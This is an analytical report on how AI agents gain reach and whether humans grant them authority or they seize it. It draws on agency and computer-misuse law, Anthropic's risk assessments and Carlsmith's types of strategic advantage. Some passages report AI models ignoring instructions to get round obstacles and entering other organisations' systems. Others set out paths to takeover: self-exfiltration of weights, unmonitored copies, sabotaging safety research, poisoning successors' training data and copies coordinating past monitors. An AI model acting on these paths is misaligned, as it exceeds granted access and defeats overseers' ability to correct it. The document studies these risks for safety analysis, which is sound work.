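The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set. The permissions-only bound is based only on who can contact whom, and assumes that anyone might pass on anything. It is easy to calculate and never misses a danger, but it produces many false alarms. The behaviour-based bound is tighter because it also uses what is known about how some of the participants act. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these notions in a small model programming language.

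The permissions-only bound on an AI assistant's authority is enormous. The assistant can write to the bookkeeper, who can empty the firm's account, telephone a newspaper or email almost anyone. Any chatbot with a single user would have nearly the same bound, so the bound can't separate dangerous assistants from harmless ones. The behaviour-based bound is much smaller because it takes account of how people behave, and bookkeepers don't empty accounts when a chatbot suggests it.

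Much of the disagreement between the grant view and the seizure view is about how long that gap will last. Some holders of the seizure view expect AI systems to know exactly which words to use. People's ordinary caution would then rule out less and less, and a system's reach would approach the permissions-only bound. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become so persuasive, so they can expect the gap to remain. Miller's analysis also assumes that software enforces its own rules correctly. A system that could break into the bank's computers would have more reach than either bound allows.

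### Counting the reach of the bookkeeper's assistant

Reach is what results when the predictable responses of other people and programs extend a set of direct permissions again and again. If P is the set of things the assistant can do directly, and F(X) is the set of things that others would predictably do in response to X, the calculation runs

R₀ = P

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ F(Rₙ)

where ∪ means that the two sets are combined. Each round keeps everything already on the list and adds the responses to it. The calculation ends when a round adds nothing new.

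The table applies this to the building firm. The responses are invented but ordinary, and the last column gives the running total.

| Round | Who acts | What joins the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The assistant | Reads the invoice mailbox; looks things up in the browser; runs code that can change the payee list; drafts a payment; writes to the bookkeeper | 5 |
| 1 | The bookkeeper | Releases a draft to a supplier's usual account; releases a draft to an account number that the assistant has put in the payee list; sends a supplier an email that the assistant has worded; holds back payment of an invoice that the assistant calls a duplicate | 9 |
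| 2 | The bank's software and the suppliers | The bank moves money to the usual account; the bank moves money to the new account; a supplier answers the email with a missing document; the unpaid supplier sends a reminder | 13 |
| 3 | A supplier and the firm's accounting program | The supplier, now paid, delivers the next load of timber; the program marks the invoice as paid when the bank reports the transfer | 15 |

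After three rounds, five permissions have led to a list of fifteen effects. The bookkeeper has switched off the sending function, but the list still includes email to suppliers because the bookkeeper copies the assistant's wording into a message and sends it. The list also includes moving money, which the assistant has no permission to do.

Reach and permissions are only loosely connected, as two small changes show. Suppose the firm disconnects the assistant from the bank, and the bookkeeper starts typing in payments from a list the assistant prepares. The assistant loses one of its five permissions, but its reach falls only from fifteen effects to fourteen. If instead the bookkeeper telephones the supplier before releasing money to any new account, the assistant keeps all five permissions but loses two effects, the release of that payment and the transfer that follows.

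The number fifteen has no meaning by itself, because someone else might divide the effects more finely. Miller similarly notes that what counts as one permission depends on the level at which a person describes the system, though the effects a program can cause stay the same. The count also measures what the assistant could do, not what it tends to do. The bookkeeper wants most of the fifteen effects.

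When the chain includes people, there is rarely a clear point at which to stop counting effects. Carpenters would use the timber and a client would move into the finished house, but each later event has less to do with the assistant. One way to set a limit is by the probability of the whole chain. If each response has a 90 percent chance of following, independently of the others, a chain of six responses succeeds about 53 percent of the time and a chain of seven about 48 percent. Long chains therefore tend to fail when a system acts once and waits. A system that notices which step failed and tries another way can sustain longer chains, so its reach grows with its capability even when its permissions stay fixed.

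Reach is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capabilities, which are what a system could do with the affordances it has now and any others it could obtain from where it is. Their example is a model that can't add two six-digit numbers by itself but can browse to an online calculator. Reachable capabilities cover only the system's own behaviour, however, while reach also includes what other people do because of it.

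The responders may also be AI agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is not enough for agents, because an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. He defines an agent's effective autonomy as its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents. In this model, one agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats every direct channel as two-way, since even an agent that only receives tasks can send back text with instructions hidden in it.

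To keep the resulting map manageable, Parisel leaves out links whose influence score falls below a threshold that the organisation chooses. The score is based on the distance between the resources the agents work with,

d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Two resources that have only the firm as a whole in common (D = 0) are at least 1/2 apart. Two resources in the finance department (D = 1) are between 1/8 and 1/4 apart.

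Suppose the building firm replaced the bookkeeper's check with a second agent that releases any draft matching the payee list. If both agents worked only inside the finance department, a threshold of 0.3 would drop the link between them from the map, even though the money moves through that link. Parisel leaves such local interactions to ordinary access controls. His method is better suited to finding surprising links between departments than to measuring everything an agent can cause.

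### Power and the standing to decide

The philosopher Bales (2024) asks in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* what it would mean for AI systems to gain power and for humans to lose it. He starts from Carlsmith's broad notion of power as anything, such as money or computing technology, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. He then distinguishes power-to from power-over.

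Power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. An assistant gains a little of it with each tool someone connects. Bales's discussion of humans losing power-to focuses on their capacity to build a good life, including getting food and shelter and forming friendships. People do not lose that capacity when they connect an assistant to an invoice mailbox.

Power-over is the ability to get others to do things they would not otherwise do. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and decides who plays where. The coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they consent and the coach uses the power for their benefit. Bales calls power-over domination only when it is illegitimate. He leaves open exactly what makes it illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use the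 power against people's interests. On his definition, someone can dominate others without ever using the power.

The assistant has some power over the bookkeeper, who releases payments that would not have gone out without its drafts. A navigation app has similar power over a driver who turns left because of it. Both cases are far from what Bales calls disenfranchisement, the loss at the centre of most discussions of AI takeover, in which humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting them is speculative.

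Authority depends on other people's recognition, which neither kind of power includes. A blackmailer has power over a victim but no authority. A building inspector who has lost the password to the permit system can't record a refusal, but the builder still isn't entitled to go ahead. *Permissions*, a set of university lecture slides, makes a related distinction between having a permission and granting one. It treats a grant as valid only if it comes from a proper authority, and holds that granting a permission obliges the grantor not to frustrate it. A software setting creates no such obligation, so the bookkeeper can disconnect the mailbox mid-task without wronging the assistant.

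A practical way to tell who has authority is to look at what happens when people disagree. A player who dislikes the position the coach chose still plays there. If a site manager thinks a payment the assistant drafted is wrong, the manager takes it up with the bookkeeper, who can delete the draft without giving a reason. Nobody has to overrule the assistant, because its draft isn't binding.

### What an ordinary deployment confers

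An ordinary deployment gives an assistant affordances, permissions, and authorisation for the tasks people ask it to do. It also gives the assistant reach that nobody has listed, some power-to and a little power-over, but it normally doesn't confer authority. Humans therefore gave the bookkeeper's assistant access but not authority, and using the word "grant" for both in step 3 doesn't justify inferring one from the other.

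The distinction between access and authority supports the grant view less than it might seem to, because a transfer moves the same money whether a tired bookkeeper approves it or the assistant has authority to make it. If access can give a system enough reach, the system might do great damage without anyone ever recognising its right to decide anything. The distinction shows that such a system would not have received authority from humans, but not that it would need authority to do the damage.

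Some deployments confer authority, usually over small matters. If a shop announces that its assistant's decision on any refund under 50 euros is final, the assistant has authority over those refunds. An assistant in another shop could have the same permission to issue refunds but lack that authority because a clerk reviews every case the next morning.

People can also give an assistant authority without changing the software. Suppose the assistant has gone a year without a mistake, and the building firm's owner tells a supplier that the firm doesn't pay any invoice the assistant has marked as a duplicate. From then on, people at the firm treat the assistant's marking as the decision, though the owner may not have noticed granting it that authority.

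## Whose permission counts: developer, user and outsider

The building firm's owner could give the assistant authority over duplicate invoices because the firm decides which invoices it pays. The owner could not have given it authority over the price of timber, which the supplier sets, or over the bank's rules for releasing money. Someone who replies that "humans supplied it" ignores this limit by treating humans as one party that can agree to anything on everyone's behalf.

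### The four parties to a grant

An ordinary deployment involves at least four parties. The developer builds the product and decides that it can browse, run code or call a mail service. The deploying business chooses the product for its staff or customers and decides which accounts they may connect. The user connects an account and sets the tasks. The outsider owns the website, system or records that the assistant acts on.

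| Party | What it can grant | What it cannot grant |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the company that makes the assistant) | The affordance itself, and default settings such as approval before sending | Agreement that the assistant may read a particular firm's mail or use a particular website |
| Deploying business (the building firm) | Permission to connect the firm's accounts, authorisation for the firm's work, and authority over the firm's own decisions | Anything that is for customers, suppliers or the bank to decide |
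| User (the bookkeeper) | Use of the accounts the bookkeeper holds, for tasks that belong to the job | Access the bookkeeper lacks, or a use the firm has forbidden |
| Outsider (the bank) | Entry to its own system, on its own terms | Authorisation to spend the firm's money |

One company can have several of these roles. Google develops its own assistant, but it is an outsider when Claude reads somebody's Gmail.

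Whether the outsider has agreed can depend on how the assistant gets access, even when the user has agreed to both routes and the messages are the same. When the bookkeeper connects the mailbox through the official connector, Google issues a token, so it knows about the connection and can cancel it. If the assistant instead opens the mailbox in a browser where the bookkeeper is already logged in, Google may not know that software is reading the messages.

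Some outsiders get no chance to agree. A supplier who mentions a divorce in an email has not consented to an assistant reading about it. Several of the recorded incidents discussed later affected companies that had no dealings with the agent's developer or user.

### What agency law says about acting for someone else

Agency law covers when one person's act counts as another's. The person who acts is the "agent", and the person they act for is the "principal". The standard American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006 and which judges often follow. In the *Restatement*, "authority" mostly concerns the power to change the principal's legal position, for example by making a contract. Even an employee who buys stamps for the office has this authority, so the term covers much more minor cases than it does in the grant view.

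Agents have actual authority to take an action when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to take it. If a building firm's owner tells the bookkeeper to pay the timber supplier's March invoice, the bookkeeper has actual authority to pay it.

Implied authority is the part of actual authority that the principal never stated. It covers steps necessary or incidental to the task, given what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. For example, a bookkeeper asked to pay the March invoice may also log in to the bank and ask the supplier for a missing reference number.

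Apparent authority depends on what a third party believes. Suppose a firm's owner has told a supplier for years that the site manager orders the timber, and then privately tells the manager to stop. If the manager orders another load and the supplier doesn't know about the change, the firm has to pay. The supplier's belief must be reasonable and must come from something the principal said or did, so an agent cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to have it.

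Implied authority is the best legal support for step 3. People who ask for a result usually agree to the ordinary means of getting it, and someone who connects a mailbox and asks for overdue invoices has surely agreed to a search of the mailbox. But this agreement covers only ordinary means. A debt collector can't justify breaking into the debtor's office by saying that the client wanted the money. Similarly, a request to check invoices doesn't imply agreement to everything a browser makes possible, even if a browser is useful for checking them.

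Apparent authority must come from the principal. If the assistant wrote to the supplier that it was entitled to renegotiate the contract, that statement alone would not bind the firm. The supplier might still believe it and send cheaper timber, which would extend the assistant's reach without giving it any more authority.

Strictly, none of these doctrines applies to the assistant as an agent. A comment in the *Restatement* says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and is instead an instrumentality of the people who use it. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after the trip. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay damages for negligent misrepresentation.

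Legal scholars have started to ask how well this works for systems that choose their own steps. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that many rules make liability depend on intent. Current AI systems don't have intentions the way people do, so under such rules there could be nobody to hold liable for harm. Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards of conduct, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and companies behind it responsible. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt treats agency law as a good guide to the problems, including agents that know more than their principals and have wide discretion. Kolt is less confident about the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which were developed for human agents and may work poorly on systems that act very fast and make decisions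 nobody can interpret.

### An open gate as permission

Agency law covers the relation between a user and whoever acts for the user. The outsider's permission falls largely under computer misuse law. In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access".

The Supreme Court interpreted the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court held six to three that he had not broken this law. According to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from areas of the computer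 that are off limits, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, because a person either can or cannot enter a part of the system.

Under *Van Buren*, the statute's word "authorization" is closer in meaning to what this report calls permission than to agreement to a particular purpose. This favours the view that open access is permission. An assistant that used the invoice mailbox to compile a file on a supplier's divorce would not have gone anywhere it was barred from.

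But the Court was deciding how far a criminal statute extends. It worried that the government's reading would make criminals of ordinary people who broke an employer's computer policy, such as a ban on personal email. It did not find that Van Buren had been entitled to sell the search. In a footnote, it also left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too, which matters a great deal for a website that lets customers in but forbids their software agents in its terms.

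### When the user agrees and the website does not

Facebook had a similar dispute years earlier. Power Ventures ran a site for managing several social media accounts in one place, and its users gave it their Facebook logins. In 2008 it ran a promotion that caused messages to go out to users' friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

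In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, accepted that the users' consent was arguably enough until Facebook sent its cease-and-desist letter. The judges compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box, and who takes a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank throws him out, he needs its permission as well as his friend's to return. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the holding as a rule that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users voluntarily shared their credentials.

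Amazon's suit against Perplexity raises the same issue for an AI agent. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and chose not to send the identifying signal that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (complaint quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

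Both companies relied on comparisons with older kinds of business. According to CX Dive, Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in a customer's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps, which respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Neither comparison fits very well. A shop can turn away a customer's personal shopper, so the right to hire one does not mean the shop must serve that person. And a delivery app takes orders through its own service, while Comet works inside an account the customer already has with Amazon.

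In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the case is decided. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her central finding, that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". *Power Ventures* used the same reasoning, treating the user and the outsider as separate parties who must both agree.

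The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026, but for a different reason. It looked at which computers communicate with each other, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon. The agent takes a screenshot of the page, sends it to Perplexity's servers, and carries out the instructions they send back. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the agent's help. It ruled out the agent because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, and the agent, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person".

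The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports their concern that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The judges found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak as well.

So the court did not decide whether a user's consent is enough without the site's. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised, because it had found that Perplexity was not accessing Amazon at all. *Power Ventures* remains in force, and the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

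The result also depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product. Ropes & Gray warn that an agent might fare differently if its developer's servers contact the website directly. A shopper would see little difference between Perplexity's product and ChatGPT Agent. But ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual browser that OpenAI hosts, so a court that followed the same reasoning could find that OpenAI was the one gaining access.

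McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as a better precedent than the one it replaced, but thinks Perplexity may still lose on other grounds. The law professor Eric Goldman, who hosts McCarthy's post on his blog, thinks the decision will encourage courts to examine what a provider does for its users, and that a provider that crosses some undefined line will become the legally relevant actor. He also raises the possibility that if users are the ones who access the site, they may be the ones who break its rules. Goldman sees a policy conflict because people should not need a lawyer before visiting a website, but Amazon did state clearly what it wanted.

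The case is still going on. In May the district court set a trial for September 27, 2027, according to Amy Miller's *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (2026). On August 18 Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, FindLaw reports, and on September 10 the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes a shift from hacking law to contract law. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have accepted.

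Under the contract argument, a customer who promised Amazon not to bring in software agents has limited what they can authorize an agent to do. The developer can then learn from the customer's consent what the customer wants, but very little about what Amazon has allowed.

### Taking what someone has entrusted

Embezzlement is the closest legal parallel to a system misusing access it was given. English judges originally defined larceny as taking property out of someone else's possession without consent, so it did not cover people who already held the property. In 1799 a London bank teller named Joseph Bazeley accepted a customer's deposit and pocketed a £100 note from it. The court held that this was not larceny, because the note had gone from the customer's hand to Bazeley's and the bank had never possessed it. Parliament made embezzlement by clerks and servants a crime the same year.

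Bazeley's defence resembles step 3. The customer had handed him the note willingly, and the bank had put him behind the counter to receive it. Legislators answered that letting someone hold money for a purpose is different from letting them keep it. The US Supreme Court later described embezzlement, in *Moore v. United States* (1895), as the fraudulent appropriation of property by someone the owner had entrusted with it. England's Theft Act 1968 goes further and treats both kinds of case as theft, since it covers people who come by property innocently and later treat it as their own.

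This does not conflict with *Van Buren*. The anti-hacking statute is mainly about gaining access to a computer, while embezzlement is about what people do with something they already hold. A person can therefore be authorized to enter a system and still misuse what they have access to.

The parallel is limited because embezzlement requires a person with fraudulent intent. No court could convict an assistant of it, though one might convict somebody who used an assistant to commit it. The history also gives some support to the grant view. Besides relying on the new crime, employers had one clerk receive the money and another keep the books, because someone who never holds the cash has a harder time stealing it. Embezzlement law shows that entrusting someone with money is not consenting to its theft, but it does make the theft possible.

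### What legal categories can settle

Courts can decide who pays for a loss, whether a website may turn an agent away and whether a developer must withdraw a feature. These decisions affect danger indirectly by changing what access companies offer and how carefully they offer it. They also help assign responsibility, which is one use of the distinction between granting and seizing authority.

These permissions don't show how dangerous a system is. An assistant that compares shoe prices in a store whose terms forbid agents may put its user in breach of contract without threatening anyone. A far more capable system might persuade a thousand users to make one lawful purchase each, with every site allowing access and every account holder consenting, and end up with equipment that no single seller would have supplied to one buyer. The Ninth Circuit judges based their finding that Comet's agent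 is a tool on the word "whoever", so the finding would not change if the agent became much better at its work.

Legal remedies also mostly come after the harm. Ten months after Amazon sued Perplexity, Perplexity's agent could still shop in Amazon's store. Amazon had won an injunction, lost it when Perplexity appealed, and amended its complaint. Such a delay is tolerable in a dispute about a store, because a court can award damages at the end, but nobody would be left to sue after a failure on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

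## From ordinary access to control that nobody granted

The bookkeeper can disconnect the firm's assistant in a minute. Step 2 of the argument holds that a capable enough system could start with this kind of ordinary access and seize enough control that nobody could disconnect it. This is hard to judge as a single claim because an ordinary deployment provides everything the system needs to begin but nothing it would need for the final stage.

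### The links of a seizure

The path has five steps: an initial channel, an action outside the task's scope, a new account or resource, persistence after the task ends, and control that humans cannot withdraw.

The initial channel is any way for the system's output to affect something else. The building firm supplied several when it connected the mailbox, the browser and the bank, so the system doesn't have to take one. A channel only requires someone or something to respond to the output, as the bookkeeper does every day.

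The system would then have to use a channel for something outside its task. The deployment's settings usually permit this already, because they tend to be broader than the task, but nobody has authorised it. For this to happen, the system would need some tendency to act without authorisation, and every human or automatic check would have to let the action through.

The tendency doesn't have to be a drive for power. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released to a small group of customers in April 2026, occasionally ignored instructions and common-sense norms to get around technical obstacles. Instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email could lead to the same kind of action.

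A new account or resource is one that nobody has set aside for the system, such as a login, money, computing power or a person's labour. The deployment may give the system a way to ask for the resource, but the system still has to obtain it, perhaps through a purchase that looks ordinary to the seller. It succeeds only if whoever holds the resource hands it over or fails to protect it. Shevlane and colleagues point out that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks, so the system would not need every skill the job requires.

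When a task ends, the host stops calling the model and the assistant stops acting. Some effects continue, such as a mail filter that keeps sorting messages, but a filter can't plan. To persist as an agent, the model has to keep running on somebody's computers. Either its developer keeps running it for some account, or a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) runs somewhere else. The building firm has no copy of the weights, so its deployment doesn't provide the second option.

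In April 2026, Anthropic judged that leaking the weights undetected would take considerable planning. Keeping an outside operation going, which includes paying for or stealing computing power, was probably near or beyond the limits of what Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic has built more capable models since then, so the estimate doesn't apply to them.

The last link is control that humans cannot withdraw, and an ordinary deployment gives a system none. Developers can retire a model, cloud companies can close accounts and banks can freeze money. For a system to have such control, all of these measures would have to fail, or people would have to depend on it so heavily that they didn't dare use them. A system might get through the earlier links unnoticed, but at this one it would have to hold out against people who were trying to stop it, which would require something like a decisive strategic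 advantage.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that every step in such a pathway needs its own evidence, because evidence for one step does not necessarily support the whole. The existing evidence is very uneven. Agents have often acted outside their scope, and some have got into systems that nobody had opened to them, but no AI system has kept control after people seriously tried to withdraw it. Showing that an agent broke into a company's server therefore establishes that the early steps are possible, but leaves most of the argument still to be made.

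The reply that "humans supplied it" is therefore true of the initial channel, partly true of the action outside the task's scope, and less and less true of each later step.

### Taking away one kind of access at a time

If a seizure relied on a particular kind of access, removing that access should close every path to it. The bookkeeper's assistant can be used to test this. Suppose the firm unknowingly uses a system that is skilled and has a strong tendency to get money for itself. The test ends if the firm's money reaches an account that the system controls. That money would be a new resource for the system. The firm's own settings can affect little beyond that point, because persistence and lasting control depend mostly on developers, banks and governments.

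| Access removed | Does a path remain? | What the removal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Yes, through a draft payment that the bookkeeper releases | Dealing with outside services becomes much harder |
| Code execution | Yes, through a draft payment | Work on many records becomes slower |
| Invoice mailbox | Yes, through a draft payment | The system knows less about suppliers, and strangers lose an easy way to plant instructions |
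| Bank connection | Yes, if the bookkeeper types in payments from a list the system prepares | A person handles every payment |
| Replies to the bookkeeper | Perhaps, if the bookkeeper releases a draft without asking about it | The system cannot explain a suspicious draft |
| Everything except replies | Only by persuading the bookkeeper | Success depends on one person's judgement |
| Everything | No | The firm no longer has an assistant |

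A kind of access is necessary if no path remains without it. It is sufficient if having it guarantees that a path succeeds. It is helpful if it makes success more likely, faster, or less dependent on any one person.

By these definitions, each kind of access in the table is helpful and none is necessary. Some channel is necessary, but any useful system has one. The whole set is not sufficient either, since assistants with all of this access work in many offices without stealing anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about a longer list of conditions that includes autonomy and persistence as well as access. Not every condition on that list is needed in every case, and all of them together are not enough to produce a catastrophe.

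The test assumes that access stays removed once someone removes it. Stix and colleagues warn that an advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access. Suppose the bookkeeper reads several times in one week that the reminders would go out sooner if the assistant could send them itself. The bookkeeper might soon turn the sending function back on, and removing it would have delayed the system by only a few days.

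How much a firm gains by removing access therefore depends on how capable the system is. If today's ordinary assistant can only reply, the firm has little to fear beyond bad advice. With the kind of system Yudkowsky describes, replies alone would be almost as dangerous as the kinds of access listed above them in the table. Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even a restrictive, small-scale deployment could pose extreme risk if the model was capable enough and badly aligned, but they did not estimate how capable it would have to be.

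This makes step 3 of the argument less useful than it appears. Every path in the table begins with something the firm supplied, but a harmless assistant would have the same access. Whether the money goes missing depends on what the system can do, what it tends to do, and how well the bookkeeper and the bank check its work.

### Powerful access inside one organisation

The bookkeeper's assistant is badly placed to start seizing control, but a model that works inside an AI company is much better placed because it writes code for the company and helps produce the data that will train later models.

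Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* addresses this situation. In its threat model, an AI system with powerful affordances inside an organisation uses them, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. The threat model excludes deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes.

Anthropic lists six pathways. A model could weaken safety research by doing much of it slightly badly, or by sabotaging a few important experiments. It could help later models by hiding weaknesses in the company's code or by corrupting their training data. It could also copy its weights to an outside server, which Anthropic calls self-exfiltration, or keep an unmonitored copy of itself running on the company's own machines.

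Only self-exfiltration and the unmonitored copy require a new resource and persistence. In the other four pathways, the model would act entirely through access that staff gave it for its work and leave any later links to its successors. A seizure could therefore span several generations of models, with no single model completing all five links.

Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity for most of the actions in question, and that limited affordances alone could not rule out any of the six pathways. The company's confidence came mainly from evidence that the model probably lacked the tendency to do these things and was not good enough at hiding them. Anthropic rated its security on the weights and other blocking measures as only a weak safeguard against self-exfiltration.

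That is more credible because it is awkward for a company to publish about its own product. It is also good evidence for step 2 in one respect, because it shows that a developer sees access given for everyday work as enough of an opening for an AI to take control that nobody granted. But everyday work at Anthropic involves far more powerful access than a building firm could supply.

Anthropic thought that if the model did try to escape, it would most likely do so as an extreme workaround in a long, difficult task where an outside copy of itself happened to be useful. The model would then be escaping without permission while trying to complete work it had been assigned.

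The April assessment put the overall risk at "very low", though higher than for earlier models. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised it to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet.

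Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August version of the assessment, also considers use by outside customers. It treats catastrophic harm from that use as less likely than from use inside the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that there are now eight pathways. The additions are undermining research at other major AI developers and decisions within major governments.

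Mowshowitz finds the list useful but doubts that ruling out eight pathways rules out everything else. He would also have included harm that a system causes incidentally while pursuing another goal. He disagrees with Anthropic about self-exfiltration. In April, the company had argued that an escaped model probably couldn't do much major or irreversible harm. By August its most capable model was an unreleased one called Model 2, and Mowshowitz sees no reason to presume that its escape wouldn't be quite bad.

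### When small grants add up

Control could also build up without any single system escaping its restrictions. Suppose 10,000 firms each connect one ledger to an assistant, and all the assistants run the same model. If each ledger records 2 million euros of payments a year, copies of one model work on the records of 20 billion euros of payments a year. Each firm granted access to its own ledger, but nobody decided to give one model access to all 10,000.

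The developer comes closest to having decided, since it knows how many customers it has and willingly signed up each one. But it could not have granted control of the total either, because the ledgers belong to the firms. Deciding to sell a product to anyone who wants it is different from deciding to put a single model in charge of 20 billion euros, which the developer might have refused to do if someone had asked.

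Something similar happens when a buyer collects a company's shares. If sixty shareholders each sell 1 percent to the same person, none of them has sold control of the company, but the buyer now has it. Many countries therefore require shareholders to disclose holdings above a few percent. The 10,000 firms get no comparable notice of how much access the model has in total.

Unlike the buyer, who can vote all the shares at one meeting, copies of a model do not automatically act as a unit. The copy that works for a plumber in Leeds has the plumber's invoices in its working text and nothing from the bakery in Lyon. Each copy also takes its instructions from its own firm. If every copy only does its job, access to 10,000 firms' ledgers gives the model no more control than accounting software has when 10,000 firms use it.

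Even a fault that all the copies share would not change this. If an update led every assistant to draft each payment twice, and tired bookkeepers released the drafts, the firms could lose a great deal of money in one night. But no system would have gained control of anything, and the firms would have switched the assistants off by morning. The total would matter to a seizure only if the copies shared an aim that their firms didn't give them and could act on it together, or at least in a correlated way.

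Sharing an aim is the easier condition to imagine, because the copies have the same weights and therefore the same tendencies in similar situations. The August *Risk Report* separates "pervasive" misalignment, which shows up across a broad range of inputs, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which needs particular conditions. Pervasive misalignment would give all 10,000 copies a common tendency, but the developer would probably see signs of it in testing. Misalignment that needs an unusual prompt might affect only three copies on a given day.

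Mowshowitz thinks this distinction is less reassuring than Anthropic suggests. The condition could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. Many copies might meet such a condition at once, after passing every test that failed to reproduce it.

Aims could also spread from copy to copy after deployment. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects this risk to grow as systems become more capable, and says companies might deliberately give their systems lasting memory and access to more shared context. These would also be grants, which people would make to improve the product.

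Anthropic had considered the spread of both aims and plans in April. Copies inside the company communicate mainly through text, which automatic monitors or employees read, so someone would probably notice a complicated plan that reached hundreds of copies within a few days. That reasoning is fairly strong for one company with good monitoring, but weaker for 10,000 separate firms whose assistants might exchange messages on the open internet, where Anthropic acknowledges there is less monitoring. It considered this risk low for Mythos Preview partly because few customers had the model. However, the plumber's assistant and the bakery's have no ordinary reason to write to each other.

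### Whether the copies could act together

Carlsmith distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage, which differ in how many AI agents are involved and what those agents would have to do.

| Type | What would have to be true | In the example of the ledgers | Carlsmith's view of how to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could take over without help from other AI agents | One copy has one ledger, which is nowhere near enough | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to any single agent |
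| Coordination | A set of agents would succeed if they coordinated, and they are able to | The copies would need a channel between firms | Prevent coordination, and rely less on AI agents to restrain one another |
| Short-term correlation | A set of agents would succeed if all sought power within a short time, even without coordinating | Thousands of copies act in the same week | Harder, because cutting off communication is not enough |
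| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long time | Copies act one by one over several years | Easier, because people can notice and correct the early cases |

An advantage from adding up small grants would belong to one of the last three types, unless the copies worked so closely together that they counted as one agent. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from ever having a unilateral advantage, and that this may well be possible. He worries more about coordination, because the only practical defence against one very capable agent may be other very capable agents, and the defenders and the agent they restrain may together be strong enough to take over.

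This could happen on a small scale at the building firm if the owner added a second assistant to check the first one's drafts. If both ran the same model, the second would not be an independent check, because a tendency that led the first to draft a bad payment might also lead the second to approve it.

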